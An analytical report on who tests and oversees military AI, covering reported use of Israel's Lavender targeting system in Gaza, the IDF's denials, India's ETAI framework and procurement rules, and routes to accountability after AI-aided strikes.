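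The Supreme Court has come closest to setting a standard from outside the military. In a 2006 ruling on targeted killings, it required the army to have well-founded information about a civilian's identity and activity before attacking them for taking part in hostilities, and required an independent investigation afterwards. The judges had individual cases in mind, and the court does not appear to have decided whether a high score from a model that is wrong one time in ten counts as well-founded information about a particular man.

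### What six officers said about Lavender

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

They said the system rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned the characteristics of known members and then searched for those characteristics in everyone else. Four of the officers said it marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

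Officers told the Guardian that before the war, several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army reportedly decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, including junior members it had not routinely tracked.

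About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that Lavender had identified Hamas affiliation correctly 90% of the time. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists, and officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence behind each name. One senior officer, identified as B., told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was presumably a mistake.

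B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth the manpower, and accepted that some strikes would hit the wrong people as a result.

The six sources' accounts are consistent with one another and include details that would be odd to invent. But Abraham shared the accounts with the Guardian before publication, so the Guardian's report does not independently confirm them.

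### What the army denies

The IDF immediately rejected these claims. In the statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. It said that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that its legal policy on who may be attacked had not changed during the war.

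According to a fuller account from the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, a trained analyst must independently examine any suggestion from the software, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the expected harm to civilians in that attack. The IDF also says that a person's inclusion in Lavender is never sufficient by itself.

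Much of this is compatible with the officers' testimony, because the army is describing what its procedures require and the officers are describing what they did in the first weeks of a war. If both are right, someone with authority waived the independent examination, and the published procedures don't show who.

The two sides contradict each other on whether the army had software that predicts who is a militant, and +972 Magazine has evidence on this that doesn't depend on its six sources. It obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit from which Microsoft withdrew some services in 2025. The speaker, introduced as "Col. Yoav", described a system that learns from lists of known militants, looks for similar people and ranks them, and said the army had used it in Gaza in May 2021. The system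 sounds much more like a predictive model than a database, though he never called it Lavender and insisted that people make the final decisions.

The IDF also says these tools make its analysts more accurate. It told the Washington Post that they had "minimized collateral damage", according to The Jerusalem Post. That could well be true, since a tired analyst with hundreds of files will make mistakes too. Confirming it would require comparing analysts' error rates on the same cases with and without the software, and the IDF has published neither set of rates.

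### How much does a 90% score prove?

Suppose the reported sample contained 300 people and the checkers judged 30 of them wrongly marked. The true error rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 14%. Among 37,000 marked people, that would be roughly 2,600 to 5,200 mistakes.

The same performance looks excellent when errors are counted against the whole population. If the system wrongly marked 3,700 people out of a population of 2.3 million, it was wrong about only one resident in 620. Whoever sets the standard has to choose between this measure and the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, which is the one that matters to a family living with a marked man.

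A sample also tests only the threshold in force when somebody draws it. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower rating. Imagine that 20,000 people score above the original threshold, and 10% of them are mistakes. Lowering it adds 10,000 people about whom the model is less sure, and 30% of those are mistakes. The overall error rate rises to about 17%:

(2,000 + 3,000) / 30,000 ≈ 0.17

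Nobody has changed a line of code, so a rule that requires a retest after each software update would not catch this.

The result of the check also depended on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data treated some civil defence workers, and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, as Hamas operatives. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker flagged by Lavender as a correct identification. The Mark 14 torpedo's testers at Newport were misled in the same way, because their depth recorder had the same error as the torpedo.

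The reported check, which took 20 seconds and confirmed the target's sex, also covered only the first step. Officers still had to work out which phone the marked man was using and whether he was at home. The check would not reveal, for example, that he had lent his phone to his brother. If the identification and the location are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time.

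The army might have been able to check more carefully. RUSI, a British defence think-tank, puts the staff of the IDF's targeting directorate in the hundreds. Working ten-hour days, 200 analysts could spend an hour reviewing each of 37,000 people and finish in under three weeks. An hour may not be enough, and those analysts had other work, so this estimate doesn't show that the army was negligent, but it does make the lack of time look more like a decision about priorities.

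Errors that get past the first check are unlikely to be caught later. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. For an error to be corrected, a unit would have to learn that it had killed the wrong man and then tell the people who maintain the software.

### New witnesses in 2026

Abraham returned to the subject in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary he directed with Rachel Szor. The title is army shorthand for collateral damage. Perry (2026) reports in *NAZA exposes Israel’s crisis of credibility over Gaza* that the film draws on 24 soldiers and intelligence personnel, some of whom, according to the filmmakers, operated or helped design the AI systems. That is many more than the earlier six, but Abraham found both groups and they may overlap.

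The film's critics have a fair point about the witnesses' anonymity. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues that the film misrepresents a system meant to limit casualties, and doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Perry also calls the anonymity a serious weakness, but adds that the reaction to the film helps explain why the witnesses are anonymous.

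That reaction began before most officials could have seen it. A spokesman for the prime minister's office said agencies were preparing rebuttals before obtaining a copy, according to *‘It hurts because it comes from within’* (Eichner, 2026). Zamir promised to examine legal action against those involved, and Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, proposed revoking the citizenship of anyone who defames Israeli soldiers, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports. Sagan's argument about near misses applies here, because an officer who knows that a targeting model is failing has seen the chief of staff threaten legal action against people who described one in public.

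Some of the evidence comes from the army itself rather than from anonymous witnesses. The IDF confirms that both tools exist, that analysts use them, and that it first used the Gospel operationally in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) also had material that the army had put online, apparently by mistake, including personal data about Gaza's residents. Human Rights Watch still could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

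The 37,000 marked people, the 90% sample, the 20-second reviews and the falling threshold still rest on testimony. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis finding that Lavender violates humanitarian law. How far that finding applies to what the army did depends heavily on these details from testimony. A test record would settle several of them, but the army has not released one.

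### Was it the politicians who wanted speed?

*Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) repeats the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

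Ben Daniel's essay is a polemic, and he heard the story second-hand. It doesn't show that Netanyahu knew about Lavender or asked anyone to loosen a check. If the exchange happened, the approval procedure was limiting attacks, the general was relying on it, and the elected leader wanted it set aside. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November, more than 400 a day. In the whole 51-day war of 2014, it attacked fewer than half as many.

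Huntington would have left the checking to the officers. Cohen would have wanted the prime minister to ask hard questions, but about how the army knew its targets were right. Peri's worry that generals dominate the cabinet doesn't help much here, because civilians were pressing the army. Levy's distinction fits rather well, since the army could be fully under civilian control while the civilians still wanted more bombing than its procedures allowed.

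### When the user writes the software

Letting an intelligence unit build its own tools has advantages. An analyst who spots a fault can tell the engineer the same afternoon. The unit also owns the code and the training data, so it avoids a problem the US Air Force complains about, that suppliers reveal too little about their models.

But a purchase gives the buyer chances to reject a system. The buyer writes a requirement, tests what arrives and can refuse to pay. Software that a unit writes for itself can go from an experiment to the basis of a bombing campaign without any of those steps. The officers describe something close to this with Lavender. They say it had been an auxiliary tool, then intelligence personnel checked a sample of its output, and within about two weeks of the war's start officers were treating that output almost as an order.

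The commander of Unit 8200 at the time had published a book under a pen name that called for a machine to generate targets and relieve the human "bottleneck". Because he had argued for such a machine, he was not the ideal person to judge whether it worked, even if he was right that analysts were too slow. The subordinates who built it for him were not ideal judges either.

Rivalry within the military is less likely to help check AI in Israel than in the United States. The Israeli army, air force and navy all belong to the IDF, under one General Staff and one chief. An air force commander who distrusts the intelligence directorate's model can complain to the chief of staff, but has no civilian secretary to support the complaint and no open hearing like those in which American service chiefs testify before Congress.

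More bodies may soon compete for AI work, though perhaps not for testing it. Calcalist's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare* reported that Zamir expected the new branch to open by early December 2026 and to oversee robots on land, at sea and in the air. The communications and cyber defence directorate has also gained an AI division, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION*. With the ministry's administration and Unit 8200, that makes at least four bodies with a claim to military AI. They could usefully test one another's models against secret data, or they could leave one another alone, as Sapolsky says American services often do. None of the four has a publicly announced duty to act as the independent tester.

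### The army's lawyer and its prosecutor

The Military Advocate General's office advises the chief of staff and other commanders on the law, including the rules for choosing targets, and also runs the military prosecution. If its lawyers approve a procedure that lets officers rely on a model after a 20-second check, and a strike mistakenly kills a family, its prosecutors must decide whether anyone committed a crime by following that procedure. Bringing charges could imply that their own office gave bad advice.

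Defenders of the arrangement can argue that Israel's civilian Attorney General also combines advice with prosecution, and that lawyers who know how the army works can better judge what a soldier should have done. The Attorney General can review the military lawyers' decisions. In 2013 the Turkel Commission, a public inquiry into how Israel investigates alleged war crimes, accepted that one officer could do both jobs but recommended stronger guarantees of the officer's independence, including a fixed term.

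The crisis of 2025 arose from a prisoner abuse case unrelated to AI. In July 2024 military police detained reservists suspected of abusing a Palestinian prisoner at Sde Teiman, a detention camp in southern Israel, and protesters, including politicians, broke into two army bases. A video of the alleged abuse was soon leaked to the press. On 31 October 2025 the Military Advocate General, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, resigned, admitting that she had approved the leak to counter what she called false propaganda against the army's legal authorities. Police arrested her within days.

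A chief prosecutor who leaks evidence from a live case, and is then suspected of covering it up, should expect to lose her post, so her removal was not in itself an attack on the office's independence. Defenders of the office worry about the events surrounding it. The mob arrived more than a year before her admission, when the only provocation was an investigation. Her successor later shelved the office's indictment of the reservists. Yoaz (2026), in *אחרי גניזת כתב האישום, "כוח 100" מחזיר בעצמו את שדה תימן*, points out that this was not an acquittal and did not erase the serious evidence described in the decision.

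Ministers have kept up the pressure. Israel National News' *‘Blood libel against IDF soldiers’* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Israel Katz, the defence minister, ordered Zamir to revoke Tomer-Yerushalmi's rights and use every available military measure against her. The courts have taken some control of the case away from ministers. The High Court, the Supreme Court's name when it hears petitions against the state, cleared the chief state prosecutor to oversee the investigation, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court freezes legal proceedings of former IDF legal chief Tomer-Yerushalmi* reports that the court has also frozen the proceedings against Tomer-Yerushalmi. The Attorney General, the office's main civilian supervisor, has been fighting to keep her job since the government voted to dismiss her in August 2025, a decision the High Court blocked.

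A military lawyer who now thinks a targeting model needs another month of tests has to say so to a chief of staff who wants AI throughout the army. The lawyer also knows that the defence minister appoints the next Military Advocate General. This probably has some effect, though outsiders can't measure it. The crisis can't explain what happened in 2023, however. If the officers are right, lawyers had stopped signing off individual junior targets two years before Tomer-Yerushalmi resigned. Splitting her old job in two would remove the conflict of interest, but the new prosecutor would still have to get the model's logs and test records from Military Intelligence.

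## Who checks military AI in India?

Israeli politicians have often served in the military, but Indian politicians rarely have. No Indian general has seized power or become prime minister, and career civil servants run most of the Ministry of Defence. Those officials largely leave operations, training and trials of new equipment to the army, navy and air force. Civilian control gives the defence minister ample authority to stop an unsafe AI system, but the minister will find it harder to get a warning from someone who works for neither the service that wants the system nor the laboratory that built it.

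### Obedient generals and generalist officials

Steven Wilkinson's *Army and Nation* (2015) asks why Pakistan had coups in 1958, 1977 and 1999 while India, which inherited parts of the same colonial army, had none. Part of his answer is that India practised "coup-proofing". It abolished the post of a single commander-in-chief over all three services, lowered the generals' place in official protocol and put civil servants between officers and ministers. According to a review published by LSE, this was deliberate policy under Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, whose party distrusted the armed forces.

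Coup-proofing may not fully explain why India has avoided coups. Another reviewer, Bommakanti (2018), highlights Wilkinson's own point that Pakistan started from a worse position, because it combined the regions that supplied the most soldiers with a populous one that supplied very few. India might have avoided coups with fewer precautions. This matters for testing because officers without a common commander, though less able to seize power, are also less likely to agree on a common way to test software.

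Anit Mukherjee, a former army officer, argues in *The Absent Dialogue* (2019) that the settlement has made the armed forces less effective. He blames politicians' and civil servants' poor knowledge of military matters, the bureaucracy's tight formal control, and the services' wide autonomy over whatever they consider their own business. Many Indians blamed political meddling for the defeat by China in 1962, and ministers afterwards became wary of questioning officers about operations. This is nearly the opposite of Cohen's "unequal dialogue", because civilians have the final say but ask few questions before deciding.

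Mukherjee's argument implies that officials will check the paperwork for AI tests closely but barely examine the evidence. A civil servant may notice that a trial report lacks a signature but not that it lacks images taken in dust. To apply the earlier three-step calculation, suppose an Indian official has a 90% chance of obtaining the test record, a 20% chance of understanding it and then a 50% chance of spotting what is missing. The chance of discovery would be 9%. More formal control, even if it guaranteed access, would raise that only to 10%, whereas tripling the chance that the official understands the record would raise it to 27%.

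Former defence officials and military officers disagree about how well the two sides communicate. Brookings India's *The Absent Dialogue* (2020) records a discussion in which the former defence secretary Sanjay Mitra said that officials and officers had talked at length before the 2019 air strike on Balakot in Pakistan. General V.P. Malik, a former army chief, thought the two sides worked together well in war but much less well in peace. Both could be right, which would be bad for testing because most of it takes place in peacetime.

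### The minister's AI council

On paper, civilian control of military AI extends up to the defence minister. The Ministry of Defence's *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), an order issued in February of that year, created two bodies. The defence minister chairs one of them, the Defence AI Council, whose members include the three service chiefs, the defence secretary and the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the ministry's network of laboratories. The council's duties include reviewing the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured" use of AI.

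But the council only has to meet twice a year, and under the order it must also guide the speedy adoption of AI at scale. In July 2022 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 AI products in one day. If the council met twice a year and spent 90 minutes of each meeting on safety, it would have less than two and a half minutes a year for each product. It can settle disputes that others bring to it, but that is too little time to find the faults itself.

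The second body, the Defence AI Project Agency, might do that work. It includes representatives of the services, DRDO, state-owned arms companies, industry and universities. Its listed duties include adopting standards for developing AI, deciding which projects come first, and reviewing whether they are on time, within budget and of high quality. The order does not require the agency to run independent tests or explicitly give it power to stop a system that fails.

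The agency's chairman is the secretary for defence production, a civil servant whose department also supervises the state-owned arms companies and the Directorate General of Quality Assurance. An inspector who rejects a state company's radar reports, a few levels up, to the official responsible for the company's output. The secretary can order the company to fix the fault quickly, but also has to explain late deliveries.

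India's arrangement has no single rule behind it. For a typical AI system it looks roughly like this:

| Power | Who mainly holds it | Who else could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The service that wants the system, which drafts its requirements | DRDO, through its guidance on trustworthy AI, and the two AI bodies |
| Running the tests | The developer, then the service in user trials, with quality-assurance staff checking technical standards | The AI council, which could order further tests |
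| Seeing the results | The service and the ministry's purchasing officials | The national auditor and parliamentary committees, if they ask |
| Stopping or waiving | The service, which can reject a system after trials, and the Defence Acquisition Council for major purchases | The defence minister and the cabinet |
| Investigating failures | The service, through a court of inquiry | The government, the auditor and the courts |

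The defence minister also chairs the Defence Acquisition Council, which can approve departures from the purchasing procedure. So a civilian has the formal power to waive a check on a major purchase, but mostly acts on advice from the people who ran the trials.

The Chief of Defence Staff, a post India created in January 2020, could in principle improve that advice. The chief is the minister's principal military adviser and heads a new Department of Military Affairs inside the ministry. At the Brookings India event, Mitra pointed to the chief's extensive powers over transfers and promotions, while Malik doubted the chief had enough power over money. Manvendra Singh, who had sat on Parliament's defence committee, feared the new department would become "another silo". The chief has no command over the services, and the defence secretary's department kept control of major purchases. The chief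 can therefore press the services to adopt a single test standard for AI, but would struggle to impose it.

The services' control over investigations predates AI. On 27 February 2019, the day after India's air strike on Balakot, an Indian air-defence missile shot down one of the air force's own helicopters near Srinagar, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground. The air force held the inquiry, and in October its chief publicly admitted the "big mistake". It also led the inquiry into an accidental missile launch in 2022. The admission suggests that an honest service can investigate itself well, but outsiders learned the conclusion without seeing the technical record that would help them judge it.

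### DRDO as builder and examiner

DRDO holds more of the powers over AI than any other Indian body outside the services. Two of its laboratories specialise in AI, and each of the others has an AI cell. The ministry described their work to Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which published the account in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). DRDO has built a portable translator from Mandarin and software that recognises disguised faces, and has field-tested AI for missiles. It is also working on automatic target recognition for torpedoes and underwater mines.

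The same list of DRDO projects includes a "framework, toolkit and methodology" for ensuring AI is trustworthy. DRDO is therefore designing the tests, building the tools to assess the results and developing many of the systems to be tested.

India's test for military AI is the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir Kamat, chairman of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), launched it on 17 October 2024. The framework was probably written by the Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory known for its work on cryptography, which Chauhan congratulated at the launch, according to The Statesman. The group is separate from the laboratories that build most of the AI, which gives it a little independence, but they all answer to DRDO's chairman.

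*Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025) lists ETAI's five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. For the truck model, reliability would mean that it still works in dust, and security would mean that an enemy could not corrupt its training data. Transparency would mean that an operator can find out why it marked a particular truck. Fairness and privacy come from civilian AI ethics and are harder to apply, though a model that makes more mistakes in one community's villages than in another's would raise a question of fairness. The ministry's later evidence to Parliament lists all the principles except privacy.

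The principles come with criteria for assessing a system, but the ministry's public descriptions don't state how many trucks a model can wrongly mark before it counts as unreliable, or how many trials a team must run to find out. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) carried the ministry's announcement, in which officials presented ETAI as a tool for both developers and evaluators but did not require them to be different people.

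ETAI also appears to be optional, since no published rule requires a laboratory to carry out the assessment. When the parliamentary committee asked what India needed to prepare for military AI, the ministry recommended adopting the "ETAI Framework or other" similar guidance. Gowri, who works at an Indian air-power think-tank, concludes that India's military AI rules rest on internal practice, without enforceable requirements or penalties.

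There is a reasonable case for DRDO's double role. India has few people who can evaluate a neural network for military use, and many of them work at DRDO. Developers everywhere test their own systems first. DRDO's weapons must then pass trials run by the service that will use them, and the services have been strict. The army and DRDO quarrelled for decades over the Arjun tank, which the government approved in 1974. The army complained that the tank was faulty and too heavy, while DRDO's supporters said the army kept changing its requirements and preferred Russian tanks. In 2010 the army tested the Arjun against its Russian-designed T-90s. It did not publish the results, but Indian newspapers reported that the Arjun had done at least as well.

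The Arjun tank shows that a second tester can be independent of the developer and still not be neutral. A defence secretary who read the DRDO and army files would have found two confident accounts that contradicted each other, and would have had no technical staff of their own to judge between them.

User trials are also weaker for AI because there may be no fresh data for them. The ministry told the committee that there was a "definite gap" in datasets for training military AI, and that much military data is classified, fragmented and in no standard form. A team short of data will want to train on all of it. If DRDO had 1,000 labelled encounters with vehicles, keeping 300 of them secret for a final test would leave developers with 30% less training data. With 10,000 encounters, they would lose 3%. India's data shortage therefore makes the models worse and also means that independent testing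 takes up a larger share of the data.

### Missing or merely secret?

No assessment of a named weapon under ETAI appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that none has been done, because the ministry would probably keep such an assessment secret. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that DRDO has used ETAI on a system now in service, and a 10% chance that the ministry would publish such an assessment. Finding no published assessment should lower the first estimate only to about 47%.

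Outsiders can learn much more from the ministry's own evidence, which listed the need to establish test standards and national ranges for AI and autonomy among the policy changes "essential" for AI in defence. Officials would be much more likely to write this if India had no settled standards than if it did. India therefore probably had no common standard for testing military AI when the ministry gave this evidence, whatever individual laboratories and regiments were doing.

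The ministry's list attributes research on autonomous weapons to state-owned companies, universities, start-ups and other organisations, whereas ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens’ crime risk* (2026) attributes it to DRDO. The list shows that such research exists, but it describes no particular weapon and doesn't show that India is close to fielding one or that anyone has approved one.

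The ministry told the committee that machine learning is not suited to verified decision-making and is "likely to result in unintended outcomes". It preferred semi-automatic control, in which AI recommends an action and a person decides. That is harder to arrange for a torpedo or a mine, which may have no link to an operator when it meets a ship. And the Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender suggest that a person may spend only a few seconds on each approval.

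### What the purchasing rules require

India's main purchasing rules are in its Defence Acquisition Procedure. According to Gowri, the version revised in April 2024 has a chapter on software that explicitly covers projects whose main deliverable is the output of an AI system. This gives the services a legal route for buying AI, but it is not a special test for it.

The wording may also leave out much of the AI that can kill people. The main deliverable of a program that ranks targets is AI output, but the main deliverable of a missile that uses AI to recognise ships is presumably the missile, so the service would buy and test it as a weapon. Ordinary missile trials can show that it flies and hits the ship, but they are too few and too expensive to show how often it would target a ferry instead.

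In early 2026 the ministry published a draft of a new procedure, with two changes that affect testing. Asianet Newsable's *Draft DAP 2026 Aims to Boost Self-Reliance, Speed Up Acquisitions* reports that subject experts would help to set a service's requirements and oversee the trials. This would directly address the shortage of expertise Mukherjee describes, if the experts come from outside DRDO and the bidding companies and can see the raw results. Trials would also take place in two stages, and the services could choose the form of the quality-assurance trials, according to the law firm JSA (2026). This second change would save time but give the services more control over how their own purchases are checked.

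JSA also reports that every supplier whose equipment passes the trials would receive compensation, even if it doesn't win the contract. This could draw in small AI firms that can't afford to enter a long competition and lose. Because passing alone would earn a supplier money, the ministry would also need to guard the test data more carefully.

It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted the draft, or with what changes. *Buying arms faster* (Business Standard, November 2026) describes India as having the money to modernise its forces but being short of time.

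The ministry has already given the services more freedom to spend. In June 2026 Rajnath Singh released new rules that let the service headquarters make purchasing decisions worth more than 1.25 trillion rupees (roughly $13 billion) on their own authority (The Pioneer, *Defence Minister Rajnath Singh releases DFPDS-2026*, 2026). A headquarters could use these powers to write the requirement for a small AI system, buy it, test it and accept it with little outside involvement. That may be sensible for a translation tool, but a cheap attack drone could get as little outside scrutiny, much as cheap American munitions can stay off DOT&E's oversight list.

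### The auditor and the wrong committee

The Comptroller and Auditor General, whose independence the constitution protects, has shown that an outsider can obtain Indian test results. In 2017 the auditor reported on the Akash, an anti-aircraft missile that DRDO designed. The air force had test-fired 20 missiles in 2014, and six had failed. With so few firings, the true failure rate could have been anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and even 12% would be worrying for a missile used to protect airfields.

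The auditor's Akash report came almost three years after the tests. That delay is tolerable for a missile with a service life of decades, because the air force could still inspect and repair its stock, but developers could have replaced an AI model many times by then. The auditor also cannot withdraw a weapon and relies on what the service recorded. Since the Akash report, the auditor has stopped putting most defence reports online, which makes such findings harder for the public to read, though Parliament still receives them.

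Two parliamentary committees have an interest in military AI, most obviously the defence committee. It published *A Review of the Working of the Defence Research and Development Organisation* (2023) and followed up the government's response a year later. In December 2025, according to ETV Bharat, it reported on the forces' high-powered AI computing cloud and recommended that technology programmes keep to their delivery dates. Late delivery is a real problem in India, but a committee that mostly asks about delays gives officials another reason to shorten trials.

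The other committee, on communications and information technology, obtained the ministry's evidence on trustworthy AI, the lack of test ranges and autonomous weapons. Its members normally deal with telephone networks and online fraud, and defence took up about eight pages of a report that also covers taxes and solar power. They asked good questions, but in their conclusions they only asked the ministry to tell them the "way-out" of the difficulties it had described. ThePrint points out that the report names no oversight body and proposes no legislation.

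India's civilian AI institutions might one day provide outside testers. The government has launched an AI Safety Institute, which works through universities and companies. It falls under a part of the national AI programme that has 204.6 million rupees over five years, about 0.2% of the programme's budget. The defence ministry also has no seat on the government's new group of senior officials for AI governance, as an opinion writer in ThePrint complains. The National Security Council's secretariat, which has a seat, could pass questions between military and civilian officials.

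### Three services, three AI budgets

The 2019 order separated the services' AI work from the start. It required each service headquarters to set aside one billion rupees a year for AI applications for five years, and gave the same amount to the joint project agency. If everyone complied, the services controlled three-quarters of the money. The army has since built its own AI centre at its telecommunications college in Mhow, the navy at a training base in Gujarat and the air force near Delhi. Gowri writes that India's defence and intelligence organisations are developing AI "in silos".

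The services disagree over joint commands, which makes this hard to change. India has 17 commands that each belong to one service. The government wants to group forces by region in "theatre commands", each with a single commander over units from all three services. An official review after the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan led ministers to recommend a Chief of Defence Staff in 2001. India did not appoint one until 2020, with orders to bring about joint commands. By the end of 2025, the government had still not set up the theatre commands.

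The air force has had the most doubts about putting forces under regional commanders. It has about 30 fighter squadrons, against an authorised 42, and fears that dividing them would leave too few in any region. At a military conference in August 2025, its chief, A.P. Singh, warned against rushing the change and suggested a joint planning centre in Delhi instead. The navy's chief, Dinesh Tripathi, said at the same conference that his service was committed to the change. While officers disagree over who should command squadrons, they are also unlikely to share their test data readily.

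Open disagreement of this kind might help civilians, as Sapolsky argues about the American services. The air force's objections gave ministers a professional case against a plan that the Chief of Defence Staff supported. No comparable disagreement over AI is visible. An Indian air force officer has little reason to publicise the errors of an army targeting model, and each service can spend its own AI budget whether or not the others' systems work.

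Separation also makes it harder to test how systems work together. If each of the three services had five AI applications that a theatre commander wanted to combine, there would be 75 possible pairings between services, and any of them could have a fault. For instance, the army's model may send a location in one format and the air force's planning tool may misread it. If all 15 applications used one tested data format, engineers could check each application against it, for a total of 15 checks. They would still need joint exercises to find subtler faults. Gowri proposes a common data standard and shared infrastructure, and the AI cloud may provide some of that infrastructure before theatre commands are set up.

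Shared infrastructure would also create dependence on foreign suppliers. Gowri writes that India uses open-source language models on Western cloud services, and the ministry told Parliament that it relies on imported AI chips. A foreign host could cut off access, as Microsoft did with some of Unit 8200's services. The ministry wants Indian models partly for that reason, though these would probably come from a small group of laboratories and companies that already plays a large role in testing.

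### The fighting of May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. The two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery until 10 May. India called the campaign Operation Sindoor, and its officials have since presented it as proof that Indian military technology works.

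The most specific claim about AI came in October 2025 from Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who had run the army's information systems during the fighting. Indian press reports quote him as saying that the army used 23 software applications, including one that gathered electronic intelligence to locate Pakistani equipment, and that AI helped it reach 94% accuracy.

Outsiders can't tell what the 94% measures. If 6% of the radio signals in an area come from hostile radars, a program that labels every signal harmless is right 94% of the time and finds no radars. The figure might instead be the share of reported radars that were really there, which would be impressive. Its value also depends on how many cases the army checked, who checked them and whether they counted radars that the software missed. Some of the 23 applications may have been ordinary software. When the committee asked what AI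 the forces currently used for surveillance, the ministry mentioned only face recognition and translation, perhaps because the rest was secret.

The government made a stronger claim for Akashteer, an automated network that helps army air-defence units track aircraft and drones and assign weapons to them. In an official publicity article in May 2025, it said Akashteer had stopped every incoming projectile. Indian officers had said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones on the night of 8 May alone. Even if none got through, drones that arrive together are not independent tests of the system, and Akashteer was only one part of a defence that included guns, jammers and the air force's missiles. Military spokespeople also acknowledged limited damage at four air bases on 10 May, so either some weapons got through or the claim covered only those that Akashteer had dealt with.

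None of this shows that the systems performed badly. India's air defences may well have done what their operators needed, and Pakistan's accounts of the fighting are no easier to verify. But combat is a good test only if someone records the misses as carefully as the hits. Less than seven weeks after the ceasefire, the ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it planned to log and monitor AI after deployment. If the systems used in May kept no such logs, even the auditor will be unable to reconstruct their mistakes.

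## Who answers when a strike aided by AI goes wrong?

Good logs would let an investigator reconstruct an AI system's mistake. Somebody must then be able to punish the people responsible, compensate the victims or change the rules. Democracies have six main ways of doing this, and each is used to answer a different question about a strike.

### Six routes and the records they need

Suppose the truck model marks a family's pickup as military, an operator accepts the label within seconds, and a commander orders the strike.

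| Route | What someone has to show | Records that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | The commander knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and did not prevent or punish them | Earlier error reports, and when the commander received them |
| Military discipline | A member of the forces broke an order or neglected a duty | The procedure in force, the operator's training, what the operator did and how long it took |
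| Criminal law | A person committed a forbidden act with a guilty state of mind | The model's recommendation, any warning on the screen, and messages between operator and commander |
| State responsibility | The state's forces carried out the strike and broke an international obligation | Who fired, and which checks were feasible beforehand |
| Legislative inquiry | Whatever the legislators want to know | Test results, waivers, the contract, and who approved fielding |
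| Compensation | The strike harmed these particular people | The time and place of the strike, and the victims' identities |

Most of these routes also need the exact version of the model, so that investigators can rerun the same video through it. A newer version may label the truck correctly, which would make the operator look careless.

The usual version of command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and an operator who honestly believed the software's label for the target probably has not committed one. The commander may still be guilty of giving an unlawful order, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the commander knew. Military discipline is easier to apply because it covers carelessness. A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, because it answers for what its armed forces do.

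Automatic records can also correct human testimony. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported the aircraft was descending, but the ship's data showed it was climbing. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. Some other counts are higher.

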